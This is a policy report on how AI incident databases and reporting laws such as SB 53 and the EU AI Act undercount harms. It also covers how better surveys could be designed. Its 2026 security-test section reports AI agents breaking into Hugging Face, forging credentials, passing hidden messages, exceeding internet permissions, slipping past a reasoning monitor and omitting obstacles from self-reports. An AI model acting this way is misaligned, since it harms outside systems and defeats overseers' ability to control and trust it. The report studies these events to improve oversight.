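*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct event to report, so databases probably undercount them.

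McGregor thinks the main obstacle at the disclosure filter is legal. A company that writes a frank account of harm creates a document that opposing lawyers may obtain in a lawsuit, so the people who know most about an AI failure have a reason not to describe it. Many companies keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". The number of undisclosed incidents may be large. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm.

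Nobody has measured how many AI incidents pass each filter. If 70% passed each one, the share that reached the database would be

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

If each of the six filters passes 70% of the incidents that reach it, 118 of every 1,000 incidents, or about 12%, would pass all six. Raising every filter's pass rate to 80% would increase that share to 26%, while making just one filter pass every incident would increase it only to 17%.

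This calculation gives every incident the same chance of passing each filter. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 incidents are conspicuous, like a fatal crash, and have a 95% chance of passing each filter, while the other half are obscure and have a 45% chance. The average chance at the first filter is still 70%, but about 368 conspicuous incidents and 4 obscure ones would now reach the database. The total is three times as high as before, but 99% of the entries would describe conspicuous incidents, so researchers would learn almost nothing about the obscure ones.

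### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support about it. Their estimates were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

The estimates start from OpenAI's statement, in October 2025, that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For December 2025, the steps are:

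1. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, of whom about 18%, or 153 million, were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received a little over 60% of web traffic to the main AI chatbots, so all chatbots together had about 243 million weekly users in the US.
3. If 0.15% of them had such a conversation, that makes about 365,000 a week.

The same steps give about 50,000 a week for January 2024. The researchers then multiplied the number of conversations by the share of responses that OpenAI's tests had classed as undesired. The reconstructed totals in the table below assume that the number of users grew steadily between the dates with data.

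| Period | Conversations | Undesired responses | Conversations with an undesired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

On these figures, there were more undesired responses, but any one conversation was less likely to produce one. The share fell from 60% in 2024 to about a third in 2025 because OpenAI released models that did better in its tests.

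The weakest assumption is the 60% rate. OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it described as challenging, and chatbots presumably do better in ordinary ones. If the true rate in 2024 was 6%, that year's estimate drops from 2.4 million to 240,000. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for a twofold error, which gives a range of 1.2 to 4.8 million, but this assumption alone could be off by more than that.

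It also affects the trend. If the newer models improved only in the hardest conversations and the rate in ordinary ones stayed at 6%, undesired responses would have tripled between the two years, as use did, instead of rising by a factor of 1.7. The researchers also had no test results for models older than GPT-4o, so they based part of the 2024 figure on a model that was not yet in use.

Other assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The 0.15% figure describes ChatGPT users in 2025, and applying it to 2024, to Americans and to other companies' chatbots is a guess. It counts people rather than conversations, so someone who had five such conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that ran over two weeks may count twice. It also covers only explicit signs, so it would miss people who hint at self-harm. A response that OpenAI classed as undesired might still have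 discouraged suicide, for example if its only fault was omitting a crisis line.

### Why 2 out of 2.4 million is not a miss rate

Comparing the database's 2 entries for 2024 with the estimate of 2.4 million bad responses does not give a miss rate, because the two numbers count different kinds of events. Both entries concern suicides, whereas most of the bad responses probably led to no physical harm and would never have made the news.

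To estimate the share of deaths the database missed, researchers would have to know how often a bad response contributes to a death. If it happened once in 100,000 times, 2.4 million bad responses would have contributed to 24 deaths, and the database would have missed 92% of them. If it happened once in a million times, they would have contributed to 2.4 deaths, and the database would have missed only 17%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would be hard to establish even with every transcript, because people who talk to a chatbot about suicide are often already at risk.

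Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies for private events like these, since a news-based database will probably never contain them.

### One event, several entries

The databases also count some events more than once. For the same question about self-harm, the OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

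Duplicates arise because the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Software compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to merge them, but this evidently doesn't catch every duplicate. For example, a suicide in February, a lawsuit in August and a settlement the following January could produce three entries about one death.

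The general stories, which the researchers call composite narratives, describe a pattern rather than an event. Even the AI Incident Database, where people edit the entries, has some. Its 12 entries for 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composite narratives, one about OpenAI's statement on users who show signs of suicidal thinking. Software estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the composites.

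Mengesha and colleagues argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts somewhat probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for AI harm as a whole, but it doesn't follow for a narrow category like the one in which 77 entries turned out to contain three cases.

Late coverage causes a different error by putting incidents in the wrong period. In September 2026, the page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed a new entry about a Kansas police officer who had used a license-plate reader to track his estranged wife. The news story was from October 2022. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the date harm began with the date under which a database listed the incident. Where both dates were known, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps exceeded 485 days.

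A chart of incidents by date of harm will make recent months look safer than they were, and its older bars will keep growing as old cases are added. If the chart uses date of entry instead, a contributor who spends a week searching for old cases can make harm appear to have risen recently.

### Why the count can rise when AI has not become more dangerous

The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. For May to July 2026, Atherton (2026) gives 148, an increase of 47%. Setting aside duplicates and late entries, the number of entries is the product of three things:

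entries = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that become entries

The table starts from an invented year with 100 entries and shows four ways for the number to double.

| | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share that become entries | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| More use | 2 billion | 1 | 10% | 200 |
| More press attention | 1 billion | 1 | 20% | 200 |
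| More dangerous systems | 1 billion | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Safer systems, far more use | 4 billion | 0.5 | 10% | 200 |

Press attention can move in the opposite direction from harm. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study which found that fatal air accidents became rarer between 1996 and 2017 while news coverage of each one increased. With AI, attention may also fade as the technology becomes routine. A chatbot that invented a court case was news in 2023, but editors may not report similar cases once they are common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects in the AI Incident Database and says that the growing underreporting probably heavily outweighs the extra attention, though it gives no measurement of either.

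One partial correction is to divide incidents by the volume of AI news. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a talk from January 2026, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related news events was stable. The website for the monitor, which OECD labels a "media discourse monitor", states that the share has fallen. Either result suggests that general interest in AI explains much of the growth in entries. But AI news includes stock prices and product launches, so a stock-market boom can lower the share even if AI causes harm just as often.

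The number of uses would be a better denominator, but companies rarely publish it. Tech Policy Press's *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

Capture–recapture estimates an unknown total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

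Suppose that one database lists 400 incidents, another lists 300, and 120 are on both. The first database then contains 120 of the second one's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, its 400 entries imply a total of 1,000:

total = (400 × 300) / 120 = 1,000

The two lists contain 580 different incidents between them (400 + 300 − 120). The other 420, or 42%, are on neither.

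*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, names the two assumptions that fail most often: that the lists are independent, and that every case has the same chance of being on a list. Both probably fail for AI incidents, because the databases draw on much the same news. If there were 2,000 incidents but journalists covered only 1,000, two databases that each chose independently from the covered incidents could have lists of 400 and 300 with 120 in common. The formula would again give 1,000, the number of incidents in the news. In fact, 1,420 incidents, or 71% of the true total, would be on neither list.

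Famous cases reduce the estimate further, because databases that draw on the same prominent news stories overlap more and so look more complete. If these cases raised the overlap from 120 to 180, the formula would give a total of 667, and only 22% of incidents would appear to be missing.

Matching errors can have the opposite effect. If the two databases described 30 of the 120 shared incidents so differently that nobody matched them, the overlap would shrink to 90 and the estimated total would rise to 1,333. Duplicates also raise the estimate. If only 300 of the first list's 400 entries were distinct incidents, the correct estimate would be 750.

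Lists can also overlap little because their compilers have different sources of information. An AI company mostly sees attacks that used its own models, so two companies would seldom report the same attack even if they published everything they knew. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, an online list of 289 reported cyberattacks that involved or may have involved AI, 57 attacks have two or more independent publishers and 201 have only one, but this does not necessarily mean that a great many attacks went unreported.

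Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method but built their self-harm estimate from usage figures. Researchers have used capture–recapture for other events that governments record poorly. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a version that allows for some incidents being more likely than others to appear in several sources. It estimates that records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and warns that some dependence between sources may remain.

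Much of the groundwork for AI already exists. Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third database, AIAAIC, into 9,001 incidents by identifying records of the same event. The number of merged records would give the overlap between the databases. However, they instructed the language model that grouped the records to keep two separate when it was unclear whether they matched. That was sensible for their purpose but would make the overlap too small. A more useful second list would come from a source journalists seldom use, such as insurance claims or complaints to regulators.

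### Incidents compared with companies' securities filings

Allmendinger and colleagues built their merged list to compare it with what companies tell investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies registered with it to describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after.

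Language models sorted incidents and passages from company filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counted as disclosed if the company's filings mentioned its type, whether or not they mentioned the incident itself.

| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
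| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which counted as disclosed because Alphabet had warned of "harmful content" in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. This counted as never disclosed because Alphabet had not mentioned that type of harm in any filing.

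The matching is lenient toward companies. Two language models independently checked a sample, and each rated 89 of 94 passages as describing the kind of harm that had occurred, but almost half of those matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. The share never disclosed also depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It is 50% with 24 types, 42% with 7 broad categories, and 26% if a mention of any AI harm is enough.

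The 50% is therefore not the share of incidents that companies concealed. The rules allow a company to leave out a risk it judges too small to matter to investors. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which can cost a company money directly, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. That contrast is hard to explain by chance, because it also appears within individual companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft.

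The share of incidents never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this does not mean that companies have become more open about their own incidents. Companies mostly added AI warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% of these additions came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company.

Companies reported the incident itself in their filings in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. This is closer to a measure of disclosure, but it covers only these filings. Tesla, for example, may have reported a crash to NHTSA without mentioning it to investors. The comparison also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents on the merged list than any registered company except Alphabet.

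The researchers started from incidents already in a database, so their comparison cannot measure how many incidents the databases lack. Researchers could estimate this at least roughly by collecting every AI incident that companies describe in their filings and counting how many the databases contain. Because journalists also read these filings, the databases probably contain a larger share of these incidents than of AI incidents in general.

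## Incident reports that AI developers must file

Companies that train the most powerful AI models must now report some incidents to governments, even if no journalist or investor hears about them. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own reporting duties. Nobody has measured what share of incidents these laws miss, but their wording leaves several gaps.

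### Who must report, and by when

The three states impose nearly identical reporting duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define these incidents by the same four categories. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a fine for failing to report.

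The EU's AI Act creates two separate reporting duties. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both the providers and the deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", only the provider must report, and the Act requires the report to go to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

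| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What starts the clock | Discovery | A determination or a reasonable belief | A reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
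| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Routine search for missing reports | No | No | Possibly, through audits from 2028 | No |
| First official summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 | None required |

All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

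The fines differ far more than the deadlines. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be fined at most $1 million (0.005% of revenue) for a first violation in any of the three states. The EU's maximum would be $600 million (3%).

### Near misses, smaller harms and deployers

Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report under the state laws involve actual harm. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a company's computers and causes $50 million of damage but no injuries. The laws list unsupervised cyberattacks among the kinds of conduct that count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage is a twentieth of the billion-dollar threshold. If an engineer had stopped the agent a minute before the attack, there would have been even less reason to report it.

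The fourth branch, on models that deceive their developers, can cover a near miss because it doesn't require harm. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A summary might mention a near miss, but developers are required to summarize their assessments rather than report individual events.

SB 53 is also inconsistent about stolen models. Its whistleblower section counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes property damage. The reporting section counts the theft only if someone dies or is injured. A theft that cost a developer $500 million but injured no one would therefore be an incident under the whistleblower section but not under the reporting section.

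Companies that use a model may see harm that its developer never hears about, but the state laws don't require them to report it. Aviation gives some idea of what a second group of reporters can add. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports. If nobody else would have filed those, about 85% of collisions would have been reported without them.

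Deployers and victims can report incidents voluntarily, like any member of the public, but officials don't have to review those reports.

### When does the clock start?

California's 15-day reporting period starts from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the law does not define discovery. Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), New York's period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

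Suppose an engineer learns on March 1 that a model has deceived its developer and disabled a monitoring system, and the company's lawyers conclude on March 20 that this is a critical safety incident. The Illinois deadline would be March 4 if the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. California's would be March 16 if discovery means learning the facts, or April 4 if it means reaching the legal conclusion. New York's wording doesn't specify which of its two tests applies if they give different dates. NHTSA's crash-reporting order is stricter, since even an unverified complaint counts as notice.

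None of these reporting periods begins while the evidence of an incident is in a log that nobody has read, so a developer that monitors its models less will have fewer deadlines to meet.

### Does anyone look for missing reports?

California and New York require officials to review developers' reports, but do not require them to search for incidents that developers left out. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether the process works.

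Illinois comes closest to requiring a check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor who examined how a developer identifies incidents could still find an unreported one. Another provision, on federal rules that could replace the state's, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to those the Illinois law requires. This suggests that legislators thought their audit covered reporting, but the section that creates the audit does not explicitly cover it.

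### Harm spread over many small events

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs to go to a higher authority and tests them on ten incidents. The cases include cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, psychological harm, and risks from several AI agents acting together.

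The paper finds that escalation depends on three layers: definitions, data, and the rule that triggers a report. A gap in one layer carries over to the later ones. For example, if a law's definition leaves out psychological harm, a company has no reason to collect data on it, and a rule that depends on those data will never trigger a report.

According to the paper, SB 53 and the EU AI Act both miss incidents partly because they assess each incident separately, which overlooks harm that accumulates, and because they use rules written for distinct events to detect continuing conditions, such as the psychological effects of talking to a chatbot. Ten cases can reveal such weaknesses, but they are too few to estimate the share of incidents that a law misses.

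Fraud illustrates the first pattern. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent cheats a million people out of $2,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold in the state laws. But the laws require the damage to arise from "a single incident", so a developer could argue that each fraud was a separate incident too small to report.

The paper proposes tolerance-based monitoring, which it borrows from financial services. A developer might, for instance, accept a limit of 10 harmful responses per million conversations. If a random sample showed a rate of 30 per million, the developer would have to report the excess, even if no single conversation was serious enough to report. This would work only if the developer could recognize harmful responses, and much of the harm may happen after the conversation ends.

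### The security-test incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The best-documented cases are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one break-in | January | Staff were gathering transcripts for an outside investigator in August | September 9 |
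| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | A review of old test runs found them on July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI: unauthorized internet access | From late May | One team saw signs at the time, but the company did not understand their significance | August 26 |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | From July 11 | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |

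The dates come mostly from the companies' own accounts. Infosecurity Magazine gives the date of Anthropic's September disclosure, and KQED quotes Hugging Face's announcement of July 16. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also disclosed a case in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

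Most of the reporting delay came before anyone understood what had happened. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, and Anthropic published its first three cases six days after finding them. Shortening a reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would speed up a report by at most 12 days, but the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

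OpenAI staff noticed part of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity disrupted an internal service. The leaders who handled the disruption did not know the significance of what the team had seen. They had the service repaired, and security tests resumed. The break-in followed within days.

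Anthropic missed its January case because its first review left out some transcripts. For the wider search that followed, Anthropic used a first scan to reduce 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again. That is encouraging but weak evidence that nothing remains. If a search has a sensitivity of s, the chance that it finds four out of four is s⁴. Even at a sensitivity of 47%, this would happen about 5% of the time:

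0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident could be harder to find.

Automated monitoring can miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed one of the three break-ins it had investigated in depth. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified its actions as causing no real harm. Another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. Developers also rely on AI agents' accounts of their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 models more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two of its tests.

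An outside tester may notice incidents that a developer would miss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August 4 report by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The American laws require the developer to report, so a tester that found such an incident would not have to tell a state.

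### Would the laws have required a report?

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told a hearing on August 10 that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which draws on reporting by Politico, likewise concludes that none of the summer's disclosed breakouts triggered the law. But the Institute for Law & AI says that whether the Hugging Face break-in triggered the laws is "far from clear" in all three states.

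The three branches that require harm are fairly easy to rule out, since the companies' accounts describe nothing on that scale. The disagreement is therefore likely to concern the branch on deception, which has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got around controls, passed messages through a system meant for other purposes and forged administrator credentials. A lawyer could call this deception, or could argue that exploiting a weakness in software is not the same as deceiving a company.
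- This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, but it did not intend them to escape the test. Some of the earlier activity took place during training, not evaluation.
- The behavior must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot" for the world, which makes this condition harder to dismiss.

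The OpenAI case is therefore less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. Anthropic's cases are easier to exclude, because the models had internet access by mistake and the company found no attempt to evade oversight or hide evidence.

The New York and Illinois laws would lead to the same dispute, because their definitions match California's. If the Hugging Face break-in qualified, and the reporting period began when OpenAI made the connection on July 20, the deadline would have been July 23 under the 72-hour laws and August 4 in California. But if the activity in late May already met the definition, and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen around the end of May.

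In the EU, the Hugging Face case looks more like a reportable incident, because the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. A five-day deadline counted from July 20 would fall on July 25. However, the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

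Even a timely report might have been incomplete. In its first public account on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the Hugging Face break-in but not the signs from late May. A week later it added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Under the state laws, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report but does not have to. A regulator that received only the first version could therefore underestimate how long an incident lasted and how far it spread.

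### Incentives to report or stay silent

Those who expect companies to stay silent argue that a report can damage a developer's reputation and help people who want to sue it. Wei and Heim add that a system meant for learning and one meant for punishment need opposite designs, and that those who report incidents may trust an agency more if it cannot punish them. California separates learning from punishment more than Illinois does. Its reports go to an emergency office, and only the attorney general can sue for a fine. In Illinois, the developer must also send the report to the attorney general.

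On the other side, an incident may become public anyway, and the developer will look worse if it tried to hide it. A simple model compares these risks. Let D be the cost of disclosing, q the chance that the incident would otherwise come out, F the fine for not reporting, and R the extra damage to a company caught hiding an incident. Disclosure is cheaper when

D < q × (F + R)

Suppose that disclosure would cost $20 million and the state fine is $1 million. For disclosure to be worthwhile, R would have to exceed $199 million if a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, or $39 million if the chance is 50%. The state fine hardly affects either result. A fine of $600 million, the EU maximum for the company with $20 billion in revenue, would make disclosure worthwhile by itself, even at a 10% chance. Companies may also disclose because they think it is right or want others to learn from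 the incident, but the model doesn't include these motives.

The 2026 cases give some support to the view that the risk of exposure affects disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. Security researchers, executives and others in the industry then pressed OpenAI to share more, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had less reason to fear exposure, because the two victims it had reached by the time it published its findings had not noticed anything. It disclosed those incidents anyway, but only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, which probably reduced the damage to Anthropic's reputation.

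These examples cannot show how often companies stay silent, because a successfully hidden incident would not be among them. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the German wiki episode for weeks before it became public, which is a reason for caution.

Whistleblowers can make exposure more likely. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update the employee monthly on the investigation. New York's act has no comparable section.

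The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who sees a worrying log may have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The high harm thresholds for reporting also weaken the protection. A company that doesn't report an incident below them has not broken the reporting rule, so an employee would need another violation or a catastrophic danger to qualify for protection.

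Outside groups can also pressure developers, but mainly over public documents. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make this argument because the framework was public, but it could not have checked a confidential incident report against what happened.

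OpenAI has since asked California to toughen SB 53, which it once opposed. A company that already discloses incidents has a commercial reason to want competitors required to do the same, because those that disclose nothing can appear safer.

### What is known about reports filed so far

No count of the reports filed under SB 53 appears to be public. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page on the law, explains that developers must submit risk summaries. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. Mengesha and colleagues note that authorities in the EU have no duty to combine the reports they receive or share them with the public.

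Beginning January 1, 2027, California's emergency office must give the legislature and the governor summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, and they must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

A summary with no incidents in it would be hard to interpret. Suppose that five incidents met the definition and that each independently had a 14% chance of reaching the state, the rate at which hospitals had recorded harm in the first national audit. The chance of no reports at all would be

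0.86⁵ ≈ 47%

The 14% figure comes from medicine and is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that an empty summary would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. A summary with a few incidents would also be hard to check, because anonymization could prevent outsiders from telling whether it included an incident they knew about.

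## How to design a survey or reporting rule that misses less

A government could measure how many AI incidents go unreported by building an audit into a survey. For example, a statistical agency could survey 1,000 organizations every quarter about their AI use and AI incidents, then check the answers against computer logs at 100 of them chosen at random.

NASA once ran a similar survey of pilots without such an audit. According to the National Academies, it asked pilots how many flights and hours they had flown, then how many times they had experienced each of a wide range of safety events. Dividing events by flights or hours would have given rates, but a National Academies committee found that many of the counts were implausibly large and that pilots had often rounded their answers. Wood reported in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009) that a review had warned against using the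 data to measure rates or trends. The committee thought that asking pilots to consult their logbooks would have reduced the rounding.

### What to ask, and whom

A question about "AI incidents" in general would leave each organization to choose its own definition. The form could instead list specific events:

- someone acted on wrong information from an AI system and suffered an injury or a financial loss;
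- an AI agent deleted, changed or sent out data without permission;
- the organization reversed an AI system's decision about a person because it was wrong or unfair;
- a person or a safeguard stopped one of these events just before it caused harm.

For every "yes", the form would have fields for the date, the AI system and a sentence on what happened. The agency could then remove events that do not qualify, count near misses separately and look for each incident in the logs.

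The questions on AI use would list business functions, such as marketing and accounting, and ask separately about employees' use of AI for their own tasks, which many firms do not count as use by the business. The same survey should ask about both incidents and use, because calculating an incident rate requires both.

A three-month period is a compromise, because organizations forget more incidents over a longer period and misdate a larger share of them over a shorter one. Calendar quarters also match the periods for which many companies keep accounts. To bound the answers, the agency would send each organization the incidents it reported last quarter and ask only for new ones. An organization's first interview has no earlier report to bound it, so the agency would leave it out of the results. If each organization took part for five quarters, one in five interviews would be a first interview,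 and the agency would have to interview 1,250 organizations every quarter to get 1,000 usable answers.

The head of IT may know which AI tools a company has bought but not which customers have complained about them, so a second person who handles complaints or security problems should answer the questions about incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports were the most common source of new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also reported some. Two people can report the same event, which is another reason to ask for the date and the system involved.

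### Reminding respondents of earlier answers

People can overlook things even with a list in front of them. Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues (2004), in *The Impact of Interviewing Method on Measurement Error in Panel Survey Measures*, tested this on 1,033 people in Britain, most of them from households likely to have low incomes. Interviewers showed them cards listing pensions, benefits and other income, and asked which they had received over roughly the past year and a half. About three quarters let the researchers check their answers against government records. Among those interviewed in the ordinary way, 22% of child benefit recipients and 50% of incapacity benefit recipients did not report receiving the benefit.

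The researchers reminded two other randomly chosen groups of their answers from the previous interview, a method called dependent interviewing. One group heard the reminder before the question, and the other only after leaving out something they had reported last time. The share who failed to report child benefit fell to 4% and 8%, with no significant rise in false reports.

Reminders helped much less with incapacity benefit, which 42% and 35% of recipients still failed to report, because most of those people had not reported it at the previous interview either. Lynn and colleagues estimated that basing reminders on the previous three interviews instead of only the last one would remove about a third of the remaining omissions among such people.

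Without reminders, people missed 78% of the benefits that had stopped before the last few months of the period, but only 9% of more recent ones. A firm could similarly forget an AI tool it tried in January and had dropped by February, so the form should explicitly include tools no longer in use.

For the AI survey, the agency might ask, "Last quarter you reported using AI in marketing. Is that still the case?" This should work well for chatbots, since *The Effects of Dependent Interviewing on Responses to Questions on Income Sources* found that reminders helped most with items that were common or easy to forget. It would do little for new incidents, which have no earlier answer. People may also simply agree with the reminder. *Evaluating the Effect of Dependent Interviewing on the Quality of Measures* warns that this could make respondents' circumstances look more stable than they are. The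 audit would show whether firms were still reporting AI tools they had abandoned.

### Confidentiality and immunity in aviation

The most relevant experience with protecting people who report incidents comes from aviation. In May 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration began collecting incident reports and promised not to use them against the people who sent them. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could punish them, according to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. NASA, which has no such power, took over in April 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

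The system offers two protections. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA may not use a report to punish anyone. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way, on four conditions set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
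- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reynard, who directed the system, thought it might have succeeded without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports for punishment. The wording of the deadline for pilots is also worth copying. The period starts when a pilot should have noticed a violation, even if the pilot didn't, whereas California's starts when a developer discovers an incident.

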